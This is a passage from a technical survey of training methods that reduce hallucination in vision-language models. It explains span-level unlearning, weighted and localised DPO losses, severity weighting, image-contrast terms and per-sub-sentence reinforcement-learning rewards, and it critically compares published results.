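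The reversed sign is the likely cause. For a one-token span, the gradient of EFUF's loss with respect to the log-probability has magnitude 0.3 whether the word has a probability of 0.20 or 0.0002, and the loss has no lower limit. In experiments with text models, *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) found that reversed training by itself quickly destroys a model's usefulness and ends in gibberish. It proposes a loss whose gradient shrinks as the unwanted text becomes unlikely. According to the formula in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), that loss is FDPO's term for dispreferred segments multiplied by a constant. FDPO therefore includes this safeguard, while EFUF has to rely on its other two terms and on short training.

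EFUF's improvement may also be shallow. In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) took a LLaVA model trained with EFUF and fine-tuned it on 140 of the examples that had originally led it to hallucinate. Its CHAIRs rose from 41.8 to 48.9 percent, almost back to the 49.4 percent measured before EFUF. Human judges found a much smaller relapse, with hallucinations rising from 24 to 29 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent before EFUF. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples from the model's original training data raised CHAIRs to 48.2 percent and the human-judged rate to 27 percent. This second result is more worrying in practice, because developers often adapt a model after its anti-hallucination training.

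Fang and colleagues' own method, SARE, keeps EFUF's data and its three terms. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would best bring the hallucinations back and computes the penalty there, so the model has to avoid the errors over a neighbourhood of weights. CHAIRs was 34.4 after this training and 34.6 after the same 140 examples. In their experiments with mPLUG-Owl, training for more than one pass over the data still caused a sharp drop on POPE, so early stopping is still needed.

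They did not run the relearning test on FDPO or DPA. Some of the fragility may come from suppressing output. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning methods that mainly change the decoder, the part that writes the text, cause only superficial forgetting and lead the model to produce text that the image doesn't support. The paper instead changes the vision encoder, which Sarkar and colleagues, Gunjal and colleagues, and Xing and colleagues do not train.

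## Preference pairs that concentrate the signal on the error

A loss that acts only on marked spans does not constrain the rest of the answer, so DPA and EFUF need extra terms to keep the text fluent. A less drastic option is to apply DPO to whole answers, using pairs that differ only at the error. The preferred answer is then a corrected copy of the rejected one, and much of the text they share cancels out of the loss. The amount that cancels depends on where the first difference falls.

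### What cancels in a near-identical pair

Write $\rho(u\mid c)$ for the log-ratio of a single token $u$ after the text $c$, that is, $\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x,c)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid x,c)$. The quantity inside the DPO loss is then a difference of two sums, multiplied by $\beta$:

$$\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)=\sum_t\rho(y_{w,t}\mid y_{w,<t})-\sum_t\rho(y_{l,t}\mid y_{l,<t})$$

Suppose every word of the broccoli caption is one token and the fork is its only error. The corrected caption ends in "spoon" and is otherwise the same. Each of the 19 words before that point appears in both sums after identical text, so its two terms are equal and cancel in both the loss and the gradient at every step of training. Only $\rho(\text{spoon})-\rho(\text{fork})$ remains. Ordinary DPO then contrasts two words in the same place, much as DPA does with a single phrase, but without anyone having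 to mark the span.

The real caption is less convenient, because "blue" is its fifth word. Its corrected version has "white" there, "behind" instead of "in front of", and "spoon" instead of "fork". The two captions share 15 words, but only the first four follow identical text. The word "shirt" comes after "white" in one caption and after "blue" in the other, so the model computes its probability from two different internal vectors, $h_w$ and $h_l$. For the output layer, which turns these vectors into scores, the contribution of a shared word $u$ to the gradient is proportional to

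$$(e_u-p_w)\,h_w^\top-(e_u-p_l)\,h_l^\top$$

where $e_u$ is a vector with a 1 at the position of $u$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the model's predicted probabilities in the two contexts. This is zero if the contexts produce the same vector. It is also close to zero if the model is almost certain of the word in both. Otherwise something is left over, and it makes the shared word more likely after the correct text and less likely after the wrong text. The model learns, for example, that "table" is a worse continuation of "stands in front of a", although there is a table in the picture.

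These leftovers are small for each word, but they add up. RLHF-V's answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. If each segment covers two words, about 59 words are unchanged, and if the corrections fall at random places, roughly 43 of those come after the first correction. If training raises the log-probability of each of these 43 words by only 0.05 in the corrected answer and lowers it by 0.05 in the original, the difference in log-probability between the answers grows by 4.3. To get the same growth from the corrected segments alone, training would have to make every right word 1.5 times as likely and every wrong word a third less likely. The loss can therefore fall a long way while the probability of the errors hardly changes.

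### Extra weight on the corrected words

Yu and colleagues deal with this by counting the corrected segments more heavily. Their dense DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces each answer's log-probability, under both the trained model and the reference, with a weighted average:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

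Here $y_u$ are the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ are the tokens in corrected segments, and $N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$ keeps length alone from changing an answer's score. Yu and colleagues use $\gamma=5$, which gives the five wrong words in the broccoli caption 62.5 percent of its weight instead of 25 percent.

Because of the division by $N$, the words shared by both captions don't fully cancel. The original caption has $N=40$ and the corrected one $N=30$, so the opening words "A man in a" are weighted by 1/40 in the original and 1/30 in the correction, and training slightly raises their probability. If the correction were longer than the error, training would lower it. This effect is at least 15 times smaller than the effect on "spoon" or "fork", so it probably does little harm. Averaging also shrinks the difference between the answers by a factor of $N$, so the loss saturates much later than in ordinary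 DPO. A comparison of the two methods therefore tests the effect of averaging as well as the extra weight.

Yu and colleagues made that comparison with Muffin. The table gives the share of answers in which human judges found a hallucination. Their own test, MHumanEval, combines the 96 MMHal-Bench questions with 50 image descriptions.

| Training | MHumanEval, any type (%) | Positions (%) | Numbers (%) | MMHal-Bench (%) |
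|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs | 57.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 54.2 |
| Dense DPO on the corrected pairs | 55.5 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 52.1 |

The full recipe included fine-tuning on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about images with answers written by people. That step accounts for half of the total improvement on MHumanEval, and most of the rest comes from the preference pairs. The extra weight adds two points, or three answers out of 146. The weighting improved results on positions, worsened them on numbers, and made no difference for objects (21.9 percent either way). Yu and colleagues conclude that dense DPO makes better use of the corrections, but a gap of three answers could easily be chance.

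The evidence for the pairs themselves is better. When Yu and colleagues trained on 2,200 ranked pairs from Sun and colleagues' project instead of their own corrected answers, hallucination fell more slowly, and 200 corrected answers reduced it as much as all 2,200 ranked pairs. The ranked answers came from another model and differ from the corrections in quality as well as format, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format either.

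### Ending the pair with the sentence

Another way to avoid leftovers is to stop soon after the two answers diverge. SENTINEL, whose detector-based labels an earlier section described, pairs two candidates for the next sentence of a description, and Peng and colleagues train on them with a loss they call C-DPO. With $c$ for the description so far, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the preferred and rejected sentence, DPO on such a pair is

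$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x,c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x,c)}\right)\right]$$

This loss is the same as ordinary DPO on the two longer texts, $c$ followed by $s_w$ and $c$ followed by $s_l$, because the terms for $c$ cancel. Nothing follows the sentences, so no later text adds noise. Within the sentence, though, the signal is as coarse as before. The model wrote the two candidates separately, so they may share hardly any wording, and the loss pushes down the probability of every word in the rejected one. The gain in precision comes from spreading one label over perhaps 15 words instead of 100.

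Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) retested the published SENTINEL model alongside their own in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.4 to 12.6 percent on Object HalBench. Peng and colleagues measured a larger drop for their best variant, from 52.7 to 4.3 percent. On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell from 32.5 to 14.6 percent, but coverage also fell, from 50.5 to 43.7 percent, so the model mentioned less of what was in the images. On MMHal-Bench's open questions, it hallucinated about as often as before (58 percent of answers, compared with 57).

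The new test also casts doubt on Peng and colleagues' finding that improvements on objects carry over to relations. Lim and colleagues found that accuracy on AMBER's relation questions fell from 58.5 to 48.7 percent. The original test showed a rise in F1, but both results may be right, because F1 can rise while accuracy falls if a model starts to favour one of the two answers. Accuracy on attributes rose from 77.7 to 80.0 percent.

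### Weighting by severity

The methods so far treat a wrong shade of blue and an invented person alike. Xiao and colleagues wanted training to deal with the serious errors first. Their trained detector flags the hallucinated sentences in an answer and rates their severity from 1 to 3, and LLaVA then rewrites the answer using these findings. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer $y_w$ and the original the rejected one, $y_l$. The loss, HSA-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a severity score $S$. With $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, as in ordinary DPO, it is

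$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,S\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$S$ is the average severity over all sentences of the answer, counting sentences without errors as 0. A single hallucination of severity 3 in a five-sentence description gives $S=0.6$, a lighter penalty than in ordinary DPO, where the factor is always 1. Averaging guards against a bias towards length, but a serious error in a long answer can then count for less than a moderate one in a short answer.

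The factor also undoes the cancellation because it applies to the whole rejected answer. A word in the shared opening now has a coefficient of $1-S$ instead of zero. With $S=0.6$, training makes the shared opening more likely. If the broccoli caption had a severity of 2, the coefficient would be $-1$, and training would make "A man in a" less likely even though nothing is wrong with it. How much this matters depends on how closely LLaVA's rewrites follow the originals.

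*Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, HD-DPO, which uses the same loss but measures severity differently. GPT-4V corrects the answer and lists the types of error in each sentence. The model being trained then judges its own sentence. The sentence scores 0.5 if the model identifies the error unaided, 1 if it needs GPT-4V's explanation first, and 1.5 if it still misses the error. HD-DPO multiplies this score by a second one, which is 1 for one type of error plus 0.5 for each further type, with a factor of 1.2 if an object is wrong.

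The broccoli caption has an object, an attribute and a position error, so its second score, severity, is $2\times1.2=2.4$. It would be 1.2 if the model recognised the problem at once and 3.6 if the model still didn't recognise it after GPT-4V's explanation. Severity mostly measures how hard it is to get the model to recognise an error, which seems a better guide to where to focus training than how much the error would mislead a reader.

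HD-DPO also selects training images for which added noise makes the model's description much less certain and a worse match to the picture. During training, it multiplies the image features of the regions where errors occurred by the severity score, so that the model attends to them more. For a mild error with a score of 0.5, however, this would weaken those features.

In both original papers, the weighted loss did better than ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs. A more recent test did not reproduce this. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with each loss on 8,386 preference pairs released by the HSA-DPO project, keeping all other settings the same. The table gives the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object. Xu and colleagues' figures are for CHAIR, and the others are for Object HalBench.

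| Test | Before (%) | Ordinary DPO (%) | Severity-weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | 46.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Qwen-VL | 36.0 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 47.3 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 53.0 | 37.7 | 38.0 |

Object HalBench has 300 descriptions, so the gap in the first row amounts to four descriptions and the gap in the last row to one. In the new test, the two losses also scored about the same on AMBER's hallucination rate (25.2 percent for ordinary DPO and 25.1 for the weighted version) and coverage (49.9 and 50.0). On the adversarial questions of POPE, both had an F1 of 83.9, slightly below the untrained model's 84.2.

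Alqahtani and colleagues also tried a milder use of severity, which leaves the answers' log-ratios unchanged but requires a larger gap between them when the error is severe. This preserves the cancellation. This version reached 36.0 percent on Object HalBench, the best result in the study. But with their settings, the most severe error shifts the number inside $\sigma$ by only 0.05, which increases the initial gradient by about 2.5 percent, so the severity term can hardly explain the result. These runs also used different data, since two commercial models had checked the pairs and LLaVA had repaired some of those they rejected. A second run with the same loss, stricter checking and more repairs ended at 40.3 percent. The difference between these two runs is much larger than the difference between ordinary and severity-weighted DPO.

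The new test covers only one model, with one run per method, and its training was far less effective than the original. With 8,000 pairs, Xiao and colleagues' model was already below GPT-4V's 13.6 percent, while none of the new runs got below 36 percent. A severity weight might matter more once training has removed the easy errors, but so far the evidence for it consists of small gains in two papers by the people who proposed it.

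The same papers have much stronger evidence that the quality of the pairs matters. When Xiao and colleagues had LLaVA rewrite answers without first detecting the errors, 42.1 percent of descriptions still contained a hallucinated object after training, barely better than before. With coarse feedback from GPT-4V instead of sentence-level feedback, the figure was 17.0 percent. Xu and colleagues reduced the rate from 47.3 to 6.1 percent with ordinary DPO on 5,000 randomly chosen images, and to 4.1 percent with image selection, weighting and the attention change together. They don't report coverage, so part of the drop could come from shorter or vaguer descriptions.

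In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained separate models on 1,000 samples of each type of error. Training on object errors lowered the CHAIR rate from 47.3 to 36.7 percent, and training on attribute errors lowered it to 37.7. Since CHAIR only counts objects, the effect was not limited to the type of error in the training pairs. Either the model learns something general from such pairs, such as relying more on the image, or it becomes more cautious overall.

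### Separate terms for segments, tokens and the image

Instead of choosing one level of detail, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, add several together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CHiP}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{response}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

The response term is ordinary DPO. The segment term is close to dense DPO and puts extra weight on text that differs between the answers. The method finds this text automatically by searching the rejected answer for stretches of more than two tokens that don't occur in the preferred one. "Fork" is too short to qualify alone, so the extra weight would also fall on the neighbouring tokens.

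The token term is less targeted than its name suggests, because it applies to every token in the rejected answer, whether or not that token is wrong. At each position, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's predictions and the reference model's, then sums these values over the answer. In the published formula, only the part for the rejected answer produces a gradient, and the loss falls as the trained model moves away from the reference along that answer.

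The image term leaves the text alone and changes the picture. It asks the model to prefer the correct answer with the original image over the same answer with a noisy copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,x)}\right)$$

Here $m_w$ is the original image, $m_l$ the noisy one, and $x$ only the prompt. The terms for words that the model predicts equally well with either image, such as "of" in "plate of broccoli", nearly cancel. This concentrates the signal on words that depend on what the picture shows, and it requires no labels.

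Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 7B on about 5,000 corrected pairs from the RLHF-V project, with $\lambda=3$. Before training, 14.1 percent of the model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object.

| Terms in the loss | Descriptions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|
| Response only (ordinary DPO) | 11.0 |
| Response and image | 9.8 |
| Response, segment and token | 9.2 |
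| Response, image and token | 8.6 |
| Response, image and segment | 6.1 |
| All four | 4.9 |

The finer text terms alone improve on ordinary DPO by less than two points. Combined with the image term, they improve on it considerably more, and the segment term contributes most of that gain. Each added term also trains the model harder on the same pairs, which may explain some of the improvement. Coverage on AMBER is consistent with this, since it stayed at 61.0 percent with ordinary DPO but fell to 57.8 percent with CHiP. The hallucination rate fell from 48.6 percent before training to 38.9 percent with DPO and 24.5 percent with CHiP. The choice of noisy image also mattered. Training with a completely black image instead left the hallucination rate on Object HalBench at 9.4 percent, presumably because the model can distinguish a black image from a real one without using any detail.

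In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues reported that Muffin's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 50.5 to 12.2 percent. For the CHiP experiments, Fu and colleagues started from the version of Muffin that had only the VQAv2 fine-tuning, and measured 21.5 percent before any preference training. If the two measurements are comparable, ordinary fine-tuning on short questions accounted for about three quarters of the drop.

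Token Preference Optimization (TPO), the label-free method by Gu, Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier, applies the idea behind the image term to each token separately. It weights a token by the difference that the image makes to its probability. As a logarithm, that difference is

$$s_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid v,q,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid v',q,y_{<t})$$

with $v$ for the original image, $v'$ for the corrupted one and $q$ for the prompt. If "white" has a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.2 without its details, then $s_t=1.1$. For "a", the difference is close to zero.

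Such a weight doesn't require comparing the two answers, so it works for pairs that share little text. But if the model hallucinates a fork from learned associations in a rejected answer, the word "fork" may be just as likely when the image is blurred. It then gets a low score, while the correct "broccoli" beside it gets a high one. Penalising tokens in proportion to $s_t$ would penalise "broccoli" more than "fork", so a sensible scheme has to reverse the weights for rejected answers.

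### Medical phrases and the lesions behind them

In a radiology report, one word such as "left" can decide whether the report is correct. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, therefore drop the shared text from the preference loss altogether. They build pairs by editing only the medically decisive words in the model's own answer. If the answer is wrong, the edit corrects it, and if it is right, the edit introduces a plausible error. Their method, FIRE-MPO, then sums the implicit reward $r$ over the edited spans alone:

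$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_i r(v,y_i^+)-\sum_i r(v,y_i^-)\Big)+\gamma\log\sigma\Big(\sum_i r(v',y_i^-)-\sum_i r(v',y_i^+)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the correct and incorrect versions of span $i$, each with its preceding text, and $v$ is the scan. The method creates $v'$ from $v$ by using a segmentation model to locate the lesion or body part in question and covering it with noise.

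The second half of the loss trains the model to prefer the false statement when noise hides the evidence. This is meant to stop the model from guessing correctly for the wrong reasons. It is an odd target, because the noisy scan supports the false statement no more than the true one, and the honest response would be that the scan is unclear. The weight $\gamma$ is only 0.1, and the measured effect is small. Adding this half raised the average score over three medical datasets from 69.3 to 69.7, but lowered the score for chest X-ray reports from 81.8 to 80.7. Noise over the lesion worked better than noise over the whole image (68.4) and much better than a black image (60.7).

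Removing the shared text from the loss lets the model drift from its reference again. To limit this drift, FIRE-MPO adds a Kullback–Leibler term, in both directions, at every token. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, scored 71.6 on chest X-ray reports before training, 58.4 after training without this term, and 80.7 after training with it. DPA also needed a term to keep the model near its reference.

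Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues also examined which words receive the learned reward. They had three trained versions of the model score the same correct X-ray reports, and recorded which version had raised the probability of the medical words most. FIRE-MPO's model did so in 59 percent of reports, ordinary DPO's in 14 percent, and a third method, MMedPO, in the rest. For non-medical words, DPO's model ranked first most often (36 percent). This supports the concern that much of what whole-answer training changes is phrasing, although the comparison only ranks the models and doesn't measure the share of reward that falls on medical words.

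This study is one of the few that separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of the loss. The table gives accuracy on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, for two kinds of pair and two losses.

| Pairs | Ordinary DPO | FIRE-MPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers in the short style of the reference answers | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| Both answers in the model's own style | 64.3 | 68.1 |

When the pairs are in the model's own style and differ only in the edited words, changing the loss adds 3.8 points. The image part of the new loss accounts for only about 0.7 of these, so most of the gain comes from restricting the reward to the spans and anchoring everything else. This is better evidence for a localised loss than dense DPO or severity weighting has produced. However, the result comes from one medical model, and the score measures answer correctness, which is related to hallucination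 in open descriptions but not the same.

Across all three datasets, FIRE-MPO beat ordinary DPO by 5.3 points with HuatuoGPT-Vision and by 4.7 with Qwen3-VL-4B. It beat RRPO by 1.6 and 2.2 points, respectively. RRPO is an earlier method that also rewards only the differing text but doesn't corrupt the image.

### Corrections the model would never write

All these methods assume that the model could learn to write the preferred answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO depends heavily on this assumption and that many existing datasets violate it, because people or stronger models wrote the preferred answers. DPO depends on it because its ideal model only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so a correction to which the reference model gives almost no probability stays improbable even when its reward is high.

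Suppose that the reference gives "fork" a probability of 0.20 and "spoon" only 0.001. To make them equally likely, training has to change their ratio by a factor of 200. With $\beta=0.5$, this reduces the factor $s$ in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.07, so the gradient is very weak even though the model would still write the wrong word as often as the right one. If "spoon" had started at 0.10, $s$ would still be 0.41 when the two words became equally likely. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 also helps, keeping $s$ at 0.37 even when "spoon" starts at 0.001, but the model is then freer to drift from the reference elsewhere.

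OPA-DPO adds a step before DPO. GPT-4V finds the hallucinations in the model's answers and revises them in detail. Ordinary fine-tuning on the revised answers then makes the model more likely to produce them, and DPO starts from the fine-tuned model. In the example, fine-tuning might raise the probability of "spoon" from 0.001 to 0.10, and DPO would then raise it further. The method needs only 4,800 examples and outperformed earlier methods that used more. However, imitating GPT-4V could also teach a weaker model to state details it cannot see.

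Lim and colleagues avoid the mismatch by having the model correct itself. Two object detectors and two larger Qwen3-VL models check the objects, attributes and relations in an answer, and a verdict counts only when both checkers agree. LLaVA-1.5 then uses this diagnosis to rewrite its answer and add missing details, so the correction is in the model's own words even though the knowledge comes largely from outside. The checkers examine the new version too, and the pipeline discards answers that still contain errors after several attempts. Lim and colleagues then train with ordinary DPO, using 5,200 pairs for the smaller model and 4,600 for the larger one.

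| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucinated object (%) | 51.4 | 12.2 | 50.4 | 11.3 |
| AMBER, hallucination rate (%) | 32.5 | 12.6 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| AMBER, coverage (%) | 50.5 | 40.8 | 51.3 | 40.4 |
| AMBER, accuracy on relations (%) | 58.5 | 66.6 | 63.0 | 77.5 |
| MME, general perception (points) | 1,456 | 1,491 | 1,528 | 1,364 |

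When Lim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of pairs with GPT-4V's corrections instead of its own, 38.4 percent of its descriptions still contained a hallucinated object, compared with 12.2 percent for self-correction. They attribute the gap to the mismatch in style and show that the untrained model assigns a much lower probability to GPT-4V's corrections than to its own answers. But they mention no repeated checking of the GPT-4V data, so the two sets probably differ in accuracy as well. They also don't report coverage for the GPT-4V-trained model. The self-corrected model lost about a fifth of its coverage, more than SENTINEL did, and the GPT-4V-trained model may simply have kept describing more.

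Self-correction also did not prevent the larger model from getting worse at other tasks. On MME, its score for reading text in images fell from 132.5 to 72.5, and its score for recognising celebrities fell from 168.2 to 127.4. Lim and colleagues suspect that the model became overly conservative and failed to use its existing knowledge.

Studies that change little besides the wording find smaller effects. In the SLAKE experiment, both answers in a pair had the same style, so the model could not benefit from a style difference between them. Using the model's own style instead of the reference style raised accuracy by 2.3 points with ordinary DPO and by 4.3 points with the FIRE-MPO loss. Peng and colleagues' test with GPT-4 rewording, described earlier, changed the hallucination rate by only half a point.

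The objection is therefore strongest against complete rewrites by another model. In a minimally corrected answer, nearly all the text is the model's own, and a word like "white" or "spoon" is usually plausible. That advantage disappears when researchers reuse the pairs to train a different model. Yu and colleagues found that training LLaVA on their corrections of Muffin's answers lowered its hallucination rate by 5.9 percent in relative terms. Adding preference training to the VQAv2 fine-tuning lowered Muffin's own rate by about 15 percent, also in relative terms.

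## Reinforcement learning with a reward for each part of a sentence

Researchers usually collect preference pairs once, before training, so the pairs can't include errors that the model starts making later. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model writes new answers throughout training. In the span-level versions, the model describes an image, and a program splits the description into sub-sentences, which are clauses or phrases that often end at a comma or full stop. A scorer gives each sub-sentence a reward, and the update makes that sub-sentence's tokens more or less likely depending on the reward.

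The main design choice is which tokens to credit or blame for a reward, a problem called credit assignment. The two methods below solve it differently, which matters most when one part of an answer leads to an error in a later part.

### Three reward models and a critic

In *FGAIF*, Jing and Du (2024) adapted the segment rewards that Wu and colleagues had used for text. They sampled descriptions of COCO images and had ChatGPT break each sub-sentence into atomic facts of three types. For the broccoli caption, these would include "there is a fork" (object), "the shirt is blue" (attribute) and "the man is in front of the table" (relation). LLaVA-1.5 then checked each fact against the image. Jing and Du expected the model to hallucinate less in these short judgements than in long descriptions. A single false fact marked the sub-sentence as hallucinated for that fact's type.

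With labels from 3,500 images, they trained three reward models, one for each type of error. Each model reads the vector at the last token of a sub-sentence, like the M-HalDetect detectors. During reinforcement learning on 14,000 further images, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t=-\sum_{l\in\{o,a,r\}}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[t=T_i]\,w_l\,r_l^i$$

where $T_i$ is the last token of sub-sentence $i$, $r_l^i$ is the output of the reward model for error type $l$, and $w_l$ is that type's weight. All other tokens have a reward of zero.

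Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, spreads these rewards over the tokens. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining reward, and credits each token according to how far the reward that follows is above or below that prediction. A false sub-sentence can therefore also lower the credit of the text before it.

The table compares versions of the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model.

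| Training | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | CHAIRs (%) | POPE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 67 | 7.0 | 81.0 |
| One general reward model | 60 | 7.0 | 81.4 |
| Three reward models (FGAIF) | 36 | 6.2 | 83.4 |
| FGAIF without the object model | 56 | 6.8 | 81.5 |
| FGAIF without the attribute model | 45 | 6.3 | 82.4 |
| FGAIF without the relation model | 44 | 6.4 | 82.6 |

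Jing and Du also report a CHAIRs of 22.0 percent for the original LLaVA, but nearly all of the drop from that figure came from the choice of starting model, which had a rate of 7.0 percent without any reinforcement learning. Descriptions are also much shorter, with an average length of 60 after FGAIF compared with 216 for the original LLaVA.

The result on MMHal-Bench is stronger, because the gap between one reward model and three is about 23 of 96 answers, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the two versions differ in where the reward applies and in whether it separates types of error, so the gap can't be attributed to location alone. For text models, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) tested these choices separately. Rewarding segments worked well only with a reward model trained to score segments, and using that model to give one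 reward per answer worked slightly worse than the ordinary method.

### A reward from a lookup table

SCAPO, the method that Long and colleagues published in September 2026 together with the DOPA labels, needs neither reward models nor a critic. Instead, a program looks up the objects in each new description in DOPA's presence table. For sub-sentence $j$ of answer $i$, the program counts the true objects that the answer has not mentioned before ($n^{\text{new}}$), the true objects that it has ($n^{\text{rep}}$), and the false objects ($n^{\text{hal}}$). The reward is

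$$r_{i,j}=\begin{cases}-r_h\,\lambda_h(n^{\text{hal}}_{i,j}) & \text{if } n^{\text{hal}}_{i,j}>0\\[2pt]-r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if the part names no object}\\[2pt]r_g\,\lambda_g(n^{\text{new}}_{i,j})+r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n^{\text{rep}}_{i,j}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The coefficients $r_h$, $r_g$, $r_{\text{rep}}$ and $r_{\text{reg}}$ set the size of each reward, and the functions $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_g$ determine how it grows with the number of objects. In the experiments, both functions are $\min(n,1)$, so two false objects cost no more than one. With the published coefficients, only four values are possible:

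| What the part names | Reward |
|---|---|
| At least one false object | −1 |
| No object in the vocabulary | −0.1 |
| Only true objects mentioned earlier | 0 |
| At least one new true object, and no false one | +1 |

If a part of a sentence names a false object, it gets no credit for anything else it gets right. The small penalty for naming no object is meant to discourage vague filler.

SCAPO uses this reward directly as the advantage of every token in the part, $A_{i,t}=r_{i,j}$. The advantage is the number that determines how strongly, and in which direction, the update pushes a token's probability. The loss is

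$$\mathcal{L}=\beta_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\min\big(A_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t},\;A_{i,t}\,\rho^{\text{clip}}_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and $\rho^{\text{clip}}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, clipping removes the incentive to raise a rewarded token's probability, or lower a penalised token's, by more than 20 percent before the model writes new answers. The first term penalises drift from the reference model, with a weight of 0.01.

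Long and colleagues make only one update per batch, so $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1 when they compute the gradient and the clipping has no effect. The update then weights the gradient of each token's log-probability in proportion to its part's reward. Only the Kullback–Leibler term and a low learning rate keep the model from changing too fast.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 312 steps, with eight descriptions for each of 128 prompts per step. The total is about 320,000 descriptions, which would be impractical to send to a commercial judge.

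### One caption under local and shared rewards

Suppose the model describes the familiar photograph like this:

> A man stands behind a table, a plate of broccoli sits on it, and a **fork** lies beside the plate.

The first two parts each name new true objects and get +1. The third gets −1 because there is no fork.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, also works without a critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, gives each a single reward $R_i$, and uses the advantage

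$$A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

for every token of answer $i$. Take the average of the three part rewards, 1/3, as the reward for this caption, and suppose the group has four captions. If the others score 1, 1 and 1/3, the mean is 2/3, the standard deviation is 1/3, and every token in this caption gets −1. If the others score 1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, the mean is 0 and every token gets +1.

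| Part of the caption | SCAPO | GRPO, better group | GRPO, worse group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man stands behind a table | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| a plate of broccoli sits on it | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| and a fork lies beside the plate | −1 | −1 | +1 |

GRPO therefore encourages or discourages the true statements and the false mention of the fork together. Much of this error averages out over many answers, as it does with ordinary DPO.

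*SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much noise a shared advantage adds to the training signal for each part. It splits the shared advantage into the part's own advantage and a remainder that comes from the other parts. If both advantages have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\kappa$, the mean square of the remainder is $2(1-\kappa)$. When the shared advantage is based on the average of $S$ independent, equally variable parts, $\kappa=1/\sqrt{S}$. The descriptions in SCAPO's training average about 6.4 parts, which would give the remainder a mean square of about 1.2, larger than the part's own variance of 1.

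Kim and colleagues tested this on composite images made of three to seven unrelated photographs, with a separate description for each. For a 2-billion-parameter model, giving each description its own advantage improved similarity to human captions by 1.3 points with three photographs and by 2.5 points with seven. In ordinary captions the parts are less independent, so the benefit may be smaller.

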